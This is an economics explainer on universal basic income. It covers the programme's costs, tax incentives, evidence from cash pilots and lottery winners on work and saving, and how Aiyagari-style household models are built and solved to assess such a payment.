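Hoynes and Rothstein estimated the cost of the same $12,000 payment at $3.0 trillion in 2017, about 75% of federal spending at the time. The payment looks more affordable today, at 44% of federal spending, largely because that spending has grown so much while the payment has stayed the same. Prices have risen by roughly a third since 2017, so a payment with the same purchasing power would now be about $16,000 a year and cost $4.3 trillion.

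### Replacing existing programmes

Many proposals count on savings from the programmes that a basic income would replace. Hoynes and Rothstein find that these savings are small unless the government cuts Social Security (the public pension) or the health programmes Medicare and Medicaid. The other transfer programmes they examine, including food assistance, tax credits and disability benefits, would together cover only about one-fifth of the cost. In 2026, everything that the Joint Economic Committee classes as income security or veterans' benefits cost $1.11 trillion, which is still only about a third of the cost of a basic income.

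Charles Murray, a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, argues that a basic income could roughly pay for itself by replacing existing programmes. Hoynes and Rothstein's estimates don't support this. Murray reaches a different result partly because he would abolish much more, including federal student loans and farm price supports. His payment would also be less than $12,000, exclude people under 21 and shrink as income rises above $25,000.

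If the government scrapped the smaller programmes and shared out the savings without raising taxes, the basic income would be about $2,400 a year, one-fifth of $12,000. In 2017, a parent of two earning $15,000 could receive more than $5,500 from the Earned Income Tax Credit. That parent would lose at least $3,100 a year, before counting lost food assistance. A disabled person receiving the maximum Supplemental Security Income payment of $735 a month would lose more than $6,400 a year.

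Older people would be worse off if even a full $12,000 a year replaced their current benefits. The average Social Security pension in Hoynes and Rothstein's figures was $1,368 a month, compared with $1,000 from the basic income. Including health care, the average household with a member over 65 received benefits worth about $30,000 a year. Replacing all of this with a basic income would cut the average senior's transfers by more than a third, and seniors with existing illnesses might struggle to buy private health insurance at a reasonable price.

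Working-age adults without children or disabilities would gain most clearly from a basic income. Their households received about $500 a year per person on average from existing programmes, adjusted for household size, compared with $12,600 for households with elderly members. A laid-off software tester of 30 with no children belongs to this group, which the present system helps least. A basic income would fill that gap, but if cuts to existing programmes paid for it, much of the money would come from pensioners, disabled people and poor parents rather than from those who gain from AI.

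### The tax on the next dollar

A basic income can change how much people work even when its net cost, which supporters sometimes treat as its true cost, is zero. Suppose again that all three people earn $60,000, so each pays $12,000 in tax and receives $12,000 back. Someone who turns down $1,000 of extra work now gives up only $800, because the other $200 would have gone to the government. If people then earn less, the tax rate has to rise to keep the budget balanced.

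The effective marginal tax rate is the share of an extra dollar that a person loses to taxes and withdrawn benefits. It rises for nearly everyone, including most of the people who gain overall. An American who pays 22% income tax and 7.65% payroll tax on an extra dollar now keeps about 70 cents of it. An additional 20% tax would reduce that to about 50 cents.

The change can be larger for poor parents. At the lowest earnings, the Earned Income Tax Credit adds 40 cents to every dollar a parent of two earns, so $1,000 of extra wages is worth $1,400. If a basic income and a 20% tax replaced the credit, the same wages would be worth $800. The families Carmody describes, who lose $90 of an extra $100, would gain from the change. But Hoynes and Rothstein cite research by Kosar and Moffitt, which found that combined rates are negative at low incomes and modest where benefits shrink, so families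 like Carmody's are less common than talk of "welfare traps" suggests.

The government can protect low earners by exempting some income, but it then has to tax the rest at a higher rate. In the original example, exempting the first $40,000 of each person's income leaves $80,000 in total to tax, and the rate rises from 20% to 45%. The break-even income rises to about $67,000, so the person on $60,000 gains $3,000 but keeps only 55 cents of each additional dollar. The choice between taxing wages and taxing spending also matters, because the two affect saving differently.

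Phasing out the grant also raises marginal tax rates. Hoynes and Rothstein consider a $12,000 payment that shrinks to nothing between the middle of the income distribution and the top quarter. This adds an average of about 27 percentage points to the marginal rate of single adults in that range, and about 55 for married couples. In the model of Chang and colleagues, the best negative income tax has a similar effect lower in the income distribution. It takes about 25 cents of each extra dollar from people in the bottom 45% of incomes and 8 cents from everyone else. The best basic income takes 8 cents from everyone. Compared with having no programme, total hours of work fall by about 7% under the negative income tax and 4% under the basic income. Part of the difference comes from the negative income tax's larger guarantee. Most of the lost hours belong to low-paid workers, so output falls by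 a smaller percentage than hours if capital stays the same.

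## What cash experiments say about work and saving

The tax rate needed to fund a basic income depends on how people respond to the payments and to the tax. Modellers need to know how much less people earn for each dollar they receive without working, which economists call the marginal propensity to earn. If someone receives $12,000 a year and earns $2,400 less, their marginal propensity to earn is a reduction of 20 cents per dollar. Modellers also need to know how people respond to a higher tax on each extra dollar they earn, and how much of a payment they save. Evidence comes from cash pilots, lotteries and Alaska's oil dividend, and the results range from no effect on work to a loss of more than 50 cents of earnings per dollar received.

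### A thousand dollars a month for three years

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment by OpenResearch, a non-profit. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were randomly assigned to the two groups and were aged 21 to 40 when they joined. Their average household income was $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

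Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients' own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. The share of recipients with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower. For every extra dollar paid, household income from other sources fell by 28 cents, and 16 cents of that was the recipient's own income.

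These estimates are uncertain. Employment fell by 2.3 points in the surveys but by 6.6 points in the reports that employers file with state unemployment insurance agencies, and the 4.1-point estimate combines the two. An earlier version of the paper estimated the income loss at about $2,000 a year.

Leisure took up the largest part of the time recipients gained. There were few signs of the better jobs, new businesses and extra study that supporters of basic income often hope for. Recipients stayed out of work about 0.8 months longer between jobs, on top of an average of 7.8 months, but they didn't end up in better jobs, and the researchers could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but hardly more likely to do it. People in their twenties seem to have cut their work most and studied slightly more, though the extra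 study could be due to chance.

The results on saving are harder to reconcile with standard theory. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that, under the usual assumptions, people who know the payments will stop after three years should save about 90% of the money and spend only about $95 a month more than the control group. Instead, recipients reported spending $284 a month more, and their net worth hardly changed. About 44% of the money is unaccounted for, probably because people forget many purchases when they answer surveys. Even if net worth rose by $5,000, which the researchers consider optimistic, recipients saved only 15% of the payments.

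Other papers from the same experiment suggest that some benefits were short-lived. Recipients' mental health improved in the first year but returned to its old level by the second. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely, but the children's school results did not improve substantially.

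### The pilots that found no effect

A German pilot seems to contradict the American one. From 2021, around 140,000 private donors funded payments of €1,200 a month to 122 people for three years (DIW Berlin, *Basic Income Pilot Project*). Recipients were aged 21 to 40 and earned between €1,100 and €2,600 a month (The Brussels Times, *Those receiving basic income do not work less*). A control group of 1,580 received nothing. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people had a job or changed jobs, and a small shift to part-time work that could be due to chance. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients' mental health and life satisfaction improved, and that they gave nearly 8% of the money to charity, family or friends.

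With only 122 recipients, though, the pilot could easily have missed an effect as large as the American one. If 90% of both groups had jobs, chance alone could move the gap between them by five or six percentage points in either direction. Bernhard and colleagues also estimate that the shift to part-time work reduced government revenue by an amount equal to about 7.5% of the payments. If German taxes and social contributions take about half of each extra euro these workers earn, their earnings fell by roughly 15 cents per euro paid, close to the 16 cents in Texas and Illinois.

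Many American pilots had too few recipients, or paid them too little, to reliably detect a modest effect on work. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Thirty used random assignment and published results on employment, and on average the share of people with a job rose by 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the 30 had at least 500 recipients. Most pilots also paid less than OpenResearch. Chelsea, Massachusetts, gave people $400 a month for under a year and found no significant effect on work. If each dollar reduced earnings by 16 cents, this payment would lower them by $64 a month, which is hard to detect. Baby's First Years, which gave new mothers $333 a month, reported no effect on their employment, but Vivalt and colleagues calculate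 that its results imply a loss of earnings per dollar similar to the one they found.

The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, reads the evidence more favourably. Its memo *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment, partly because full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes it counts. The memo combines randomized trials with other studies and participants' own accounts. Without a control group, a rise in work among recipients is weak evidence that the cash caused it, because many of these pilots ran while the whole economy was recovering from the pandemic.

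### Lottery winners

A lottery prize makes people richer without changing their wages or tax rates, so it isolates the income effect. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) uses US tax records to follow about 90,000 working-age people who won at least $30,000. It compares winners with people who won in later years, whose earnings had followed the same trend before the first group won. For every $100 won after tax, household earnings fell by $2.34 a year over the next five years.

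To compare a prize with a regular payment, Golosov and colleagues convert it into a yearly income for the rest of the winner's life. If L is the prize, k the winner's age and r the interest rate, and the winner lives to 80, the yearly income is

n = L × [r / (1 + r)] / [1 − (1 + r)^−(81 − k)].

At the study's interest rate of 2.5%, a $100,000 prize is worth about $4,070 a year to a 44-year-old winner. The winner's earnings fall by $2,340 a year, or 57 cents per dollar of that yearly income. The average over all winners is 52 cents. Because part of the lost earnings would have gone to taxes, winners give up only about 42 cents of take-home pay per dollar, and they spend the other 58 cents.

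The conversion assumes that people save most of the prize and spread it evenly over their lives, and the tax records support this. Golosov and colleagues also estimated winners' wealth from the interest, dividends and other capital income on their tax returns. This method gave $8,265 a year of extra income to spend, compared with $7,497 from the conversion formula. American lottery winners therefore behave much more like households in standard theory than the OpenResearch participants do. People may treat a large sum as wealth and a monthly payment as spending money. The OpenResearch participants were also younger and poorer, so they had more urgent uses for the cash.

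*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, uses Swedish data with better information on who could have won. It compares, for example, monthly players who held the same number of tickets in the same draw, so that only luck separated them. Winners' own earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize every year for more than ten years. The reported effect per dollar of yearly income is 14 cents, against 52 cents in the American study. Many economists concluded from such numbers that income effects were negligible, and some built models that left them out.

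Differences in definition explain half of that gap. The Swedish figure covers the winner's take-home pay, and the American one covers the whole household's earnings before tax. Measured the American way, the Swedish figure is 33 cents. An older study of Massachusetts winners by Imbens and colleagues found only 11 cents, but it counted prizes before tax and assumed an interest rate of 10%. Calculated the same way, the new American data give 13 cents.

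| Who received the money | Payment | Whose earnings | Earnings lost per extra dollar a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income adults in Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for three years | Recipient | 16 cents |
| Low-income adults in Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for three years | Household | 28 cents |
| Low- and middle-earning adults in Germany | €1,200 a month for three years | Recipient | Roughly 15 cents, possibly none |
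| US lottery winners, poorest quarter | Prize of at least $30,000 | Household | 31 cents |
| US lottery winners, all | Prize of at least $30,000 | Household | 52 cents |
| Swedish lottery winners | Prizes of all sizes | Household | 33 cents |

Income explains much of the remaining variation. In the American lottery data, the loss rises from 31 cents per dollar among the poorest quarter of winners to 67 cents among the richest. The figure for the poorest quarter is close to the 28 cents in the OpenResearch experiment in Texas and Illinois. In that experiment too, people above the poverty line cut their earnings more than people below it.

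Larger prizes reduced earnings by less per $100 won. The reduction was over $5.50 for winners of $30,000 to $300,000 but less than $1 for winners of more than $1 million, because nobody's earnings can fall below zero. The difference between Sweden and the United States remains after all these adjustments, and Golosov and colleagues warn against using one country's estimate in a model of another.

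### How people respond to the tax

Lotteries and most pilots leave the tax on work unchanged, but a basic income would raise it. Economists measure the response with elasticities. The uncompensated elasticity is the percentage change in hours when take-home pay rises by 1%. It combines the substitution effect, which encourages work, with the income effect, which discourages it. The compensated elasticity leaves out the income effect. In its simplest form, the relationship between them, known as the Slutsky equation, is

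compensated elasticity = uncompensated elasticity + marginal propensity to earn,

with the last term measured in take-home pay. Economists broadly agree that large, lasting changes in wages alter hours only modestly, so the uncompensated elasticity is small. But this does not settle, in the words of Kimball and Shapiro, whom Cesarini and colleagues quote, "whether the income and substitution effects are both large or both small".

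The size of the compensated elasticity matters a lot for a tax-funded basic income. The grant and the new tax cancel out for someone at the break-even income, so only the compensated elasticity determines how much less they work. Suppose a new 20% tax reduces take-home pay from an extra dollar from 70 cents to 50, or by 29%. With the compensated elasticity of 0.1 that Cesarini and colleagues estimate for Sweden, this person works about 3% less. If the uncompensated elasticity is zero, the American lottery data imply a compensated elasticity of about 0.4, and the person works about 11% less.

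Few experiments have changed the reward for work directly. In four American experiments that began between 1968 and 1971, families received a negative income tax with various guarantees and withdrawal rates. Comparing the results in 1985, Philip Robins found that husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three, and young people by about four. These reductions reflect both having more money and losing benefits as earnings rise. Some families also had a reason to underreport their wages to the researchers, because doing so brought a larger payment.

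In Finland's experiment, 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 in place of a basic unemployment benefit of about the same size, and they kept it if they found work. Their income while unemployed was about the same, but they gained much more from taking a job. Verho and colleagues calculated that the share of full-time pay lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits fell by 23 percentage points. Even so, the recipients worked no more than the control group in the first year. They worked about six days more in the second, but the government also tightened the rules for people on ordinary benefits that year, so the difference is hard to attribute to the basic income alone. A lack of skills or job offers may keep long-term unemployed people out of work more than weak incentives do.

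Programmes that pay only people who work give somewhat stronger employment results. Paycheck Plus, an American trial of a larger tax credit for low-paid workers without dependent children, raised employment in New York by two to three percentage points in its second and third years. In Atlanta the rise was about one point and not statistically significant. An unconditional payment lacks this incentive to work, which is a drawback if the government wants more people in work.

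### When everyone in a place gets money

Jones and Marinescu found that Alaska's oil dividend, which was $1,606 in 2019, had no effect on employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose labour markets had looked similar before the payments began in 1982. They suggest that recipients' spending may have created jobs, but the small size of the dividend could also explain why employment did not change. If each dollar of dividend lowered earnings by 16 cents, a recipient would earn about $260 less a year, too little to show up clearly in a comparison between states.

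Egger and colleagues (2022) worked with the charity GiveDirectly to measure the wider effects of cash directly in rural Kenya. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. The villages that received transfers were chosen at random from 653, as were the areas where many villages received them, so the researchers could also measure the effects on neighbours who got nothing. The transfers equalled more than 15% of the area's yearly output, but prices rose by only about 0.1% on average. Households that received nothing also spent more, because local firms sold more. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of transfers raised local output by about $2.50.

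A modeller of the United States could not simply copy that number. Donors outside the area paid for the transfers, whereas a national basic income would take the money from taxpayers in the same economy, who would then spend less. Kenyan shops and workshops also seem to have had spare capacity, so they could serve more customers without raising prices. In a country near full employment, the same extra demand would push up prices or interest rates. The study is still good evidence that studying only recipients can miss much of a transfer's effect.

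### What no pilot contains

No pilot includes the tax that would pay for a national programme. The people who received $1,000 a month in Texas did not also face a tax rate 20 points higher. The experiment also did not observe the richer people who would pay for most of the transfer, and who would have a reason to work more because the tax would make them poorer. The lottery results suggest that, if losing a dollar has the opposite effect of winning one, moving a dollar from the richest quarter to the poorest would raise the earnings of the rich by 67 cents and lower those of the poor by 31 cents, so the income effects alone would increase total earnings. The higher tax rate would discourage work for almost everyone, so the overall result depends on the compensated elasticity, which pilots do not measure.

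Pilots are also temporary, and Daruich and Fernández (2022), in *Universal Basic Income*, use a model in which households plan over their whole lives to show how much this could matter. They give every household in the model $1,000 a year and calculate the percentage change in hours worked for each 1% rise in income from sources other than work. The average change is −0.014 if the payments last four years, −0.051 if they last twenty, and −0.063 if they last for life. In the model, a four-year pilot would therefore miss more than three-quarters of the response to a permanent payment. But people who spend a temporary payment as it arrives, as most OpenResearch participants did, already react to it much as they would to a permanent one, so for them a short pilot is a better guide than the model suggests. Neither a pilot nor a lottery that covers adults for a few years can show how a lifelong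 payment would change a teenager's decision to go to college.

For these reasons, Hoynes and Rothstein argue that estimates of underlying responses, such as elasticities, may be more useful than basic income pilots for predicting the effects of a real programme. A modeller can combine an income effect from lottery data with a tax response from other studies, then calculate wages and taxes for the whole country.

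For the automation argument, the most important condition missing from the experiments is a shortage of jobs. Pay for low-wage workers was rising fast during the OpenResearch experiment, so most people who wanted work could expect to find it. If 100 people want 90 jobs and a basic income leads five of them to stop looking, employers can still fill all 90 jobs, and five people are unemployed instead of ten. The loss of output from people choosing to work less would be much smaller than in a tight labour market. But if AI lowered wages rather than leaving people without job offers, the payment would be large relative to wages, and more people might decide that working wasn't worth it. No experiment has tested a basic income under either condition.

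### Testing a model on lottery winners

Economists can test a model by running one of these experiments inside it. Daruich and Fernández built a model of the American economy with higher taxes, changing wages and parents who invest in their children. Before using it to study a basic income, they simulated giving lottery prizes to a random sample of the model's adults aged 20 to 64. They kept taxes, wages and interest rates fixed, because a few winners would not change them.

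In the model, when every winner received the average prize, about $132,000 in 2000 dollars, earnings fell by $1.92 a year for every $100 won over the next four years. When prizes varied in size as in the real data, the fall was $2.20, because small prizes have a larger effect per dollar. The real figures are $2.34 in the United States and $1.31 in Sweden. The model was not adjusted to match these figures, so its close fit to the American one supports its income effect.

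Lottery winners face no new tax, so matching their behaviour doesn't show that the model's households respond correctly to a higher tax. That response depends heavily on the Frisch elasticity, which measures how much more people work when their pay is temporarily higher. Daruich and Fernández set it at 0.5, while Cesarini and colleagues estimate 0.15 for Sweden. With a lower value, the welfare losses that Daruich and Fernández find from a basic income are smaller but still significant.

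A model in which households plan ahead can also match lottery winners easily, because real winners save most of their prizes. The OpenResearch experiment would be harder to match. A modeller could simulate giving $1,000 a month for three years to low-income households aged 21 to 40, and check whether they save almost nothing and earn about 28 cents less per dollar received. If the simulated households saved most of the money, the model would probably be wrong about how poorer people use a monthly payment, and they are the people a basic income is mainly meant to help.

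## Building a model of households that work, save and face risk

Daruich and Fernández simulate their lottery winners in an incomplete-markets model, in which households cannot fully insure against a fall in income and can borrow only up to a limit. QuantEcon's *The Aiyagari Model*, a free online lecture, traces this family of models to Truman Bewley. Many economists start from the version Rao Aiyagari published in 1994, in which households' savings are the capital that firms use, so anything that changes saving also changes wages and interest rates. Chang and colleagues added a choice of working hours and a basic income, and the equations below follow theirs.

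### The household

The economy contains a very large number of households that live forever and have the same tastes. They differ only in their luck. A household starts the year with savings a and productivity x, which multiplies the general wage. It chooses its consumption c, the share of its time it spends working h, and the savings a′ that it carries into next year (the mark ′ always means next year). It makes these choices to maximise

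V(a, x) = log c − B·h^(1 + 1/γ) / (1 + 1/γ) + β·E[V(a′, x′)].

V is the household's welfare from now on. The logarithm makes an extra dollar worth less to a richer household, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 of consumption adds as much welfare as going from $100,000 to $200,000. The middle term measures how unpleasant work is, with B setting its size and γ the Frisch elasticity. E is the average over next year's possible productivity levels, given this year's, and β, which is slightly below 1, makes the future count for less.

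The household cannot spend more than it has:

c + a′ = a + (1 − τ)(w·x·h + r·a) + G.

The wage per unit of productive labour is w, the interest rate is r, τ is a flat tax on wages and interest, and G is the basic income, a lump sum that nothing the household does can change. The borrowing limit is a′ ≥ 0, so in this version nobody can borrow.

Productivity changes at random:

ln x′ = ρ·ln x + ε,

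where ε is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ, and ρ is the share of a past shock that remains after a year. With the values that Chang and colleagues use, a worker of average productivity has about one chance in six each year of a pay cut of 19% or more. Ten years after a 19% cut, pay is still about 8% lower than it would have been. But nobody in the model is ever unable to find a job. Workers with a low x can sell as many hours as they like at a low wage, so the model can represent job loss only as a fall in pay.

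The household's best choice of hours satisfies

B·h^(1/γ) = (1 − τ)·w·x / c.

The left side is the unpleasantness of a little more work, and the right side is the value of what that work buys. The basic income raises c, which lowers the right side (the income effect). The tax lowers the right side directly (the substitution effect). With γ = 0.5, a household whose consumption rose by 10% while its take-home pay stayed the same would work about 5% less. If a 20% tax were introduced, a household at the break-even income, whose consumption stayed the same, would work about 11% less.

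The best choice of saving satisfies

1/c = β·[1 + (1 − τ)·r]·E[1/c′].

A dollar spent today is worth 1/c to a household, where c is its consumption this year. A dollar saved grows by the after-tax interest rate, and each dollar is then worth 1/c′ next year, averaged over good and bad luck, where c′ is next year's consumption. A household that has run out of savings may want to consume more than it can, in which case spending a dollar today is worth more to it than saving one. Such households spend most of any extra dollar they receive, as many of the OpenResearch participants seem to have done.

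### Firms and the government

Firms combine capital K with labour L, which counts an hour of a more productive worker as more labour. Output is

Y = K^(1 − α)·L^α,

where α is the labour share. Firms hire workers until the last unit of labour produces only as much as it costs, and they treat capital the same way. This sets the two prices:

w = α·(K/L)^(1 − α) and r = (1 − α)·(L/K)^α − δ,

where δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If each worker has more capital, the wage is higher and the interest rate is lower.

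The government pays for the basic income in the same year. Measured per household, its budget is

G = τ·(w·L + r·K),

so the payment equals the tax rate times average income. Finally, K must equal the average savings of all households, and L the average of x·h.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| β | Weight on next year's welfare | 0.948 |
| B | Dislike of work | 22.5 |
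| γ | Frisch elasticity | 0.5 |
| ρ | Share of a wage shock left after a year | 0.91 |
| σ | Typical size of a yearly wage shock | 0.21 |
| α | Labour share | 0.64 |
| δ | Yearly wear on capital | 0.10 |

Chang and colleagues chose β so that the interest rate is 4% without a basic income, and B so that people spend a third of their time working. They took the other values from earlier research.

### Why risk makes people save

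A household with two periods to live shows how a basic income affects saving. Its income is 30 now and either 50 or 10 next period, with equal chances. There is no interest and no discounting, and hours are fixed. If it saves s, its welfare is

log(30 − s) + ½·log(50 + s) + ½·log(10 + s).

Welfare is highest when s² + 30s = 200, so the household saves about 5.6. Average income next period is also 30, and a household certain to receive 30 would save nothing, so all of the 5.6 is precautionary saving. The household consumes less now because an extra dollar would be especially valuable if its income fell to 10.

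Now suppose the government pays everyone 10 and taxes income at one third. Average income is still 30 in both periods, but next period's income is now either 43.3 or 16.7. The condition becomes s² + 30s = 88.9, and saving falls to about 2.7. The right-hand side is half the square of the gap between good or bad income and the average. That gap fell from 20 to 13.3, so removing a third of the risk removes about half of the saving.

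The household is clearly better off. It consumes 27.3 now instead of 24.4, and 19.4 instead of 15.6 if its luck is bad. Luduvice (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs*, derives the consumption-equivalent gain for logarithmic preferences:

g = exp[(V_new − V_old) / D] − 1,

where D is the sum of the weights on all periods, which is 2 here. Welfare rises from 6.577 to 6.703, so the gain is worth about 6.5% of consumption.

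But household savings fund firms' capital, so if every household cut its saving from 5.6 to 2.7, firms would have about half as many machines, and pay would fall under the wage equation. Households don't take this into account, because each one's savings are too small to change wages.

The example exaggerates the size of the loss, since these households have no other reason to save. *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving* (Aiyagari, 1993) found that precaution adds less than 3 percentage points to the share of output an economy saves, for plausible amounts of risk. The published 1994 version adds that the effect could reach 7 to 14 points if earnings were variable and persistent enough. A basic income would therefore reduce precautionary saving more in a riskier economy, but it would also be worth more to people there.

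### Finding the steady state

A household needs to know wages, interest rates and taxes before it can decide how much to work and save, but these depend on what all households decide. Economists deal with this circle by guessing and correcting. For a basic income of a given size, the steps are:

1. Guess the capital stock K, the amount of labour L and the tax rate τ.
2. Calculate the wage and the interest rate from the firm's equations.
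3. Find the best consumption, hours and saving for every combination of savings and productivity. The computer starts with any guess for V, calculates the right side of the household's equation, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats this until V stops changing.
4. Apply these choices and the random wage changes to the whole population, year after year, until the share of households at each level of savings and productivity stops changing.
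5. Add up the savings and labour of all households, and divide the basic income by average income to find the tax rate that pays for it.
6. If the results differ from the guesses, move the guesses part of the way towards them and return to step 2. Stop when markets clear and the budget balances.

Step 6 changes the guess for capital only slightly each round to keep the procedure stable. If the guess is too high, the interest rate is too low and households save very little. Replacing the guess with that low level of savings would push the interest rate far too high in the next round, households would save a great deal, and the guesses could swing back and forth forever.

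Richer models follow the same steps but need many more calculations. In Luduvice's model of the American economy, households also differ in age, work experience, ability and whether they have children, which gives roughly five million combinations. For each, the computer tries up to 250 levels of saving and 50 levels of working hours. Faster methods that improve a choice step by step could stop at the wrong one, because a household can lose its food assistance by saving one dollar too much.

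The procedure finds one steady state, but there may be others. Walsh (2026), in *Proof of Steady-State Multiplicity in Aiyagari*, constructs an economy with at least three. Its households risk an income close to zero and earn a negative return on their savings. When the return falls, they may save more, because they must put more aside to have the same reserve. Total saving can then match the demand for capital at several interest rates. Walsh's example doesn't use realistic parameter values, and it can't occur with the logarithmic preferences above if hours are fixed. A basic income also makes an income close to zero impossible, so multiple steady states seem more likely before the reform than after it.

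Government budgets can create the same difficulty, because a low tax rate on a large total income can pay for the same basic income as a high rate on a small one. Höfer (2025), in *Stationary Heterogeneous-Agent Models in Continuous Time*, proves that there is an even number of steady states when the government runs a small permanent deficit, so a modeller who finds one has missed at least one other. A simple precaution is to run the procedure from several very different starting guesses and check whether it always reaches the same steady state.

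### Solving the transition

To compute the transition, the modeller first finds the old and new steady states and chooses a period long enough for the economy to settle, which is 72 years in Luduvice's model. The modeller then guesses capital, labour and the tax rate for each year, and these guesses give that year's wage and interest rate.

The computer then solves the household's problem backwards from the last year, because what a household should save in year 10 depends on the wages it expects in year 11. Next, it starts with the population of the old steady state and works forwards, applying each year's choices and adding up savings and labour. If the totals differ from the guessed path, it adjusts the whole path and repeats both steps. *Transition paths for Bewley-Huggett-Aiyagari models* (2017) compares several ways of adjusting the path and finds that one of the simplest, keeping 90%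 of the old guess and adding 10% of the new result, is usually the fastest and most reliable.

These methods can handle a surprise reform, one announced in advance, or a series of tax rises over several years, but they all assume that households know the whole future path once they hear the announcement. That assumption doesn't suit a basic income that starts only if unemployment passes some threshold, as in Anthropic's plan, because nobody would know whether or when it would begin. A model of such a plan would have to include uncertainty about the whole economy as well as about each household's wage.

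### A basic income in the Aiyagari model

Chang and colleagues compared a basic income funded by a flat 20% tax with an economy that has no taxes or transfers. The table lists long-run results, calculated from their figures, for this reform and for the 8% tax, which gives the highest average welfare.

| | No basic income | 8% tax | 20% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, as a share of average income | 0 | about 8% | 20% |
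| Change in output | – | −5% | −13% |
| Change in capital | – | −9% | −22% |
| Change in hours worked | – | −4% | −9% |
| Change in the wage | – | −2% | −6% |
| Interest rate | 4.00% | 4.52% | 5.48% |
| Gini coefficient of income after tax | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Change in average welfare | – | +0.41% | −0.27% |

With the 20% tax, Chang and colleagues find that the losses from less capital and less work slightly outweigh the gains from insurance. They report a net loss of 0.27% in their introduction and table of results, or about $110 a year for someone who spends $40,000, but 0.56% in their discussion and summary. Both figures are small. Average household income, after subtracting what is needed to replace worn-out capital, falls by 10%, with about two-thirds of the fall due to less labour and the rest to less capital.

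Weaker precautionary saving explains only part of the fall in capital. Höfer proves that total saving grows without limit as the interest rate approaches the rate at which households discount the future. That rate is 5.5% in this model, so the after-tax interest rate must stay below 5.5%. Households accept a lower return because they want a reserve. They accept 4.0% before the reform and about 4.4% after tax once they have the basic income, so the return they give up for safety shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to 1.1. If it had stayed at 1.5 points, the 20% tax on interest income alone would have raised the pre-tax interest rate from 4% to 5%. The tax therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the rise to 5.48%, and a basic income funded another way might reduce capital much less.

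Chang and colleagues also simulated a vote on the reform, in which 70.7% of workers supported the 20% version and 81.9% supported the 8% version. They attribute the large majorities to the lack of any social insurance in the economy before the reform. Support falls as wealth rises, and nobody with more than $3 million votes for the 20% version. Some rich households favour the 8% version because people save less under it, which raises the interest rate on existing wealth.

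The model starts from an economy with no taxes or safety net, which makes a basic income look better than it would in the United States, which already has both. A new tax discourages work less where people paid none before. The first few thousand dollars of guaranteed income also do more good where no other help exists.

The amount of wage risk matters even more and could reverse the result. When Chang and colleagues recalculated the best tax rate with longer-lasting shocks (ρ = 0.96 instead of 0.91), it rose to 30%, for a welfare gain of 9.2%. In a separate test with larger shocks (σ = 0.31 instead of 0.21), it rose to 24%, for a gain of 4.45%. Changing how strongly people respond to taxes made much less difference. The best rate was 12% with half the Frisch elasticity and 6% with double, and the welfare gain stayed below 1% either way.

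Other estimates of wage risk are closer to the riskier versions. Luduvice used American survey data from 2008 to 2013 and found yearly shocks that are smaller than Chang and colleagues assume but last much longer, with a ρ of about 0.98. Over a very long life, such shocks would spread workers' wages almost as widely as in the two riskier versions, and about 40% more widely than in the main one. The −0.27% is therefore weak evidence that a large basic income would lower welfare, even within this type of model.

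The welfare measure also cannot separate insurance from redistribution. Everyone in the model starts out the same, so all inequality comes from luck, and moving money from rich to poor counts as insurance that everyone would have wanted beforehand. In reality, some income differences come from talent, schooling or family, which people know about long before they start work. A basic income still helps people who started out with less, but that help is redistribution rather than insurance against a future risk.

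### A model with a stock market

Computers can only approximate an equilibrium, which doesn't prove that one exists. Kim Weston, a mathematician at Rutgers University, proves that an equilibrium exists in a model with a basic income and two investments, a stock whose dividends vary and an annuity that pays a constant income. People choose how much to work, consume and invest, and the prices of both investments adjust until supply equals demand. The proof covers any tax rate and any basic income that the tax can fund, as long as nobody's wage is zero and wages and dividends don't fluctuate too much.

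Weston's model has an unusual feature, which is that each person has a belief about how others will react to their work. Let k be the share of earnings that people keep, u the share that goes into the basic income, and n the number of people. If someone earns an extra dollar, they expect each other person to earn q dollars more. Their reward for the extra dollar is then

k + (u/n)·[1 + q·(n − 1)].

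Suppose there are a million people, who keep 80% of their earnings and share out 20%. If q is 0, people expect no reaction from others, as in the Aiyagari model, and the reward for earning an extra dollar is 80 cents. If q is 1, the reward is a full dollar, and if q is 1.5, it is $1.10. A larger basic income therefore makes everyone work less when q is below 1, more when q is above 1, and the same amount when q is exactly 1, and welfare moves in the same direction as work. The model doesn't determine q, so the direction depends on the value the modeller assumes. A value above 1 seems implausible for a whole country, because each worker would have to believe that working one more hour would make millions of strangers earn more.

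The fall in welfare when q is below 1 is also weaker evidence against a basic income than it seems. Weston derives the result for constant wages, so households have no wage risk for a basic income to insure. The welfare measure adds up everyone's gains in units of consumption, so moving a dollar from a rich person to a poor one leaves the total unchanged. The result therefore includes the welfare loss from the tax but omits the two main benefits of a basic income, insurance and redistribution. The assumed preferences also rule out an income effect on work, which the lottery studies found to be substantial.

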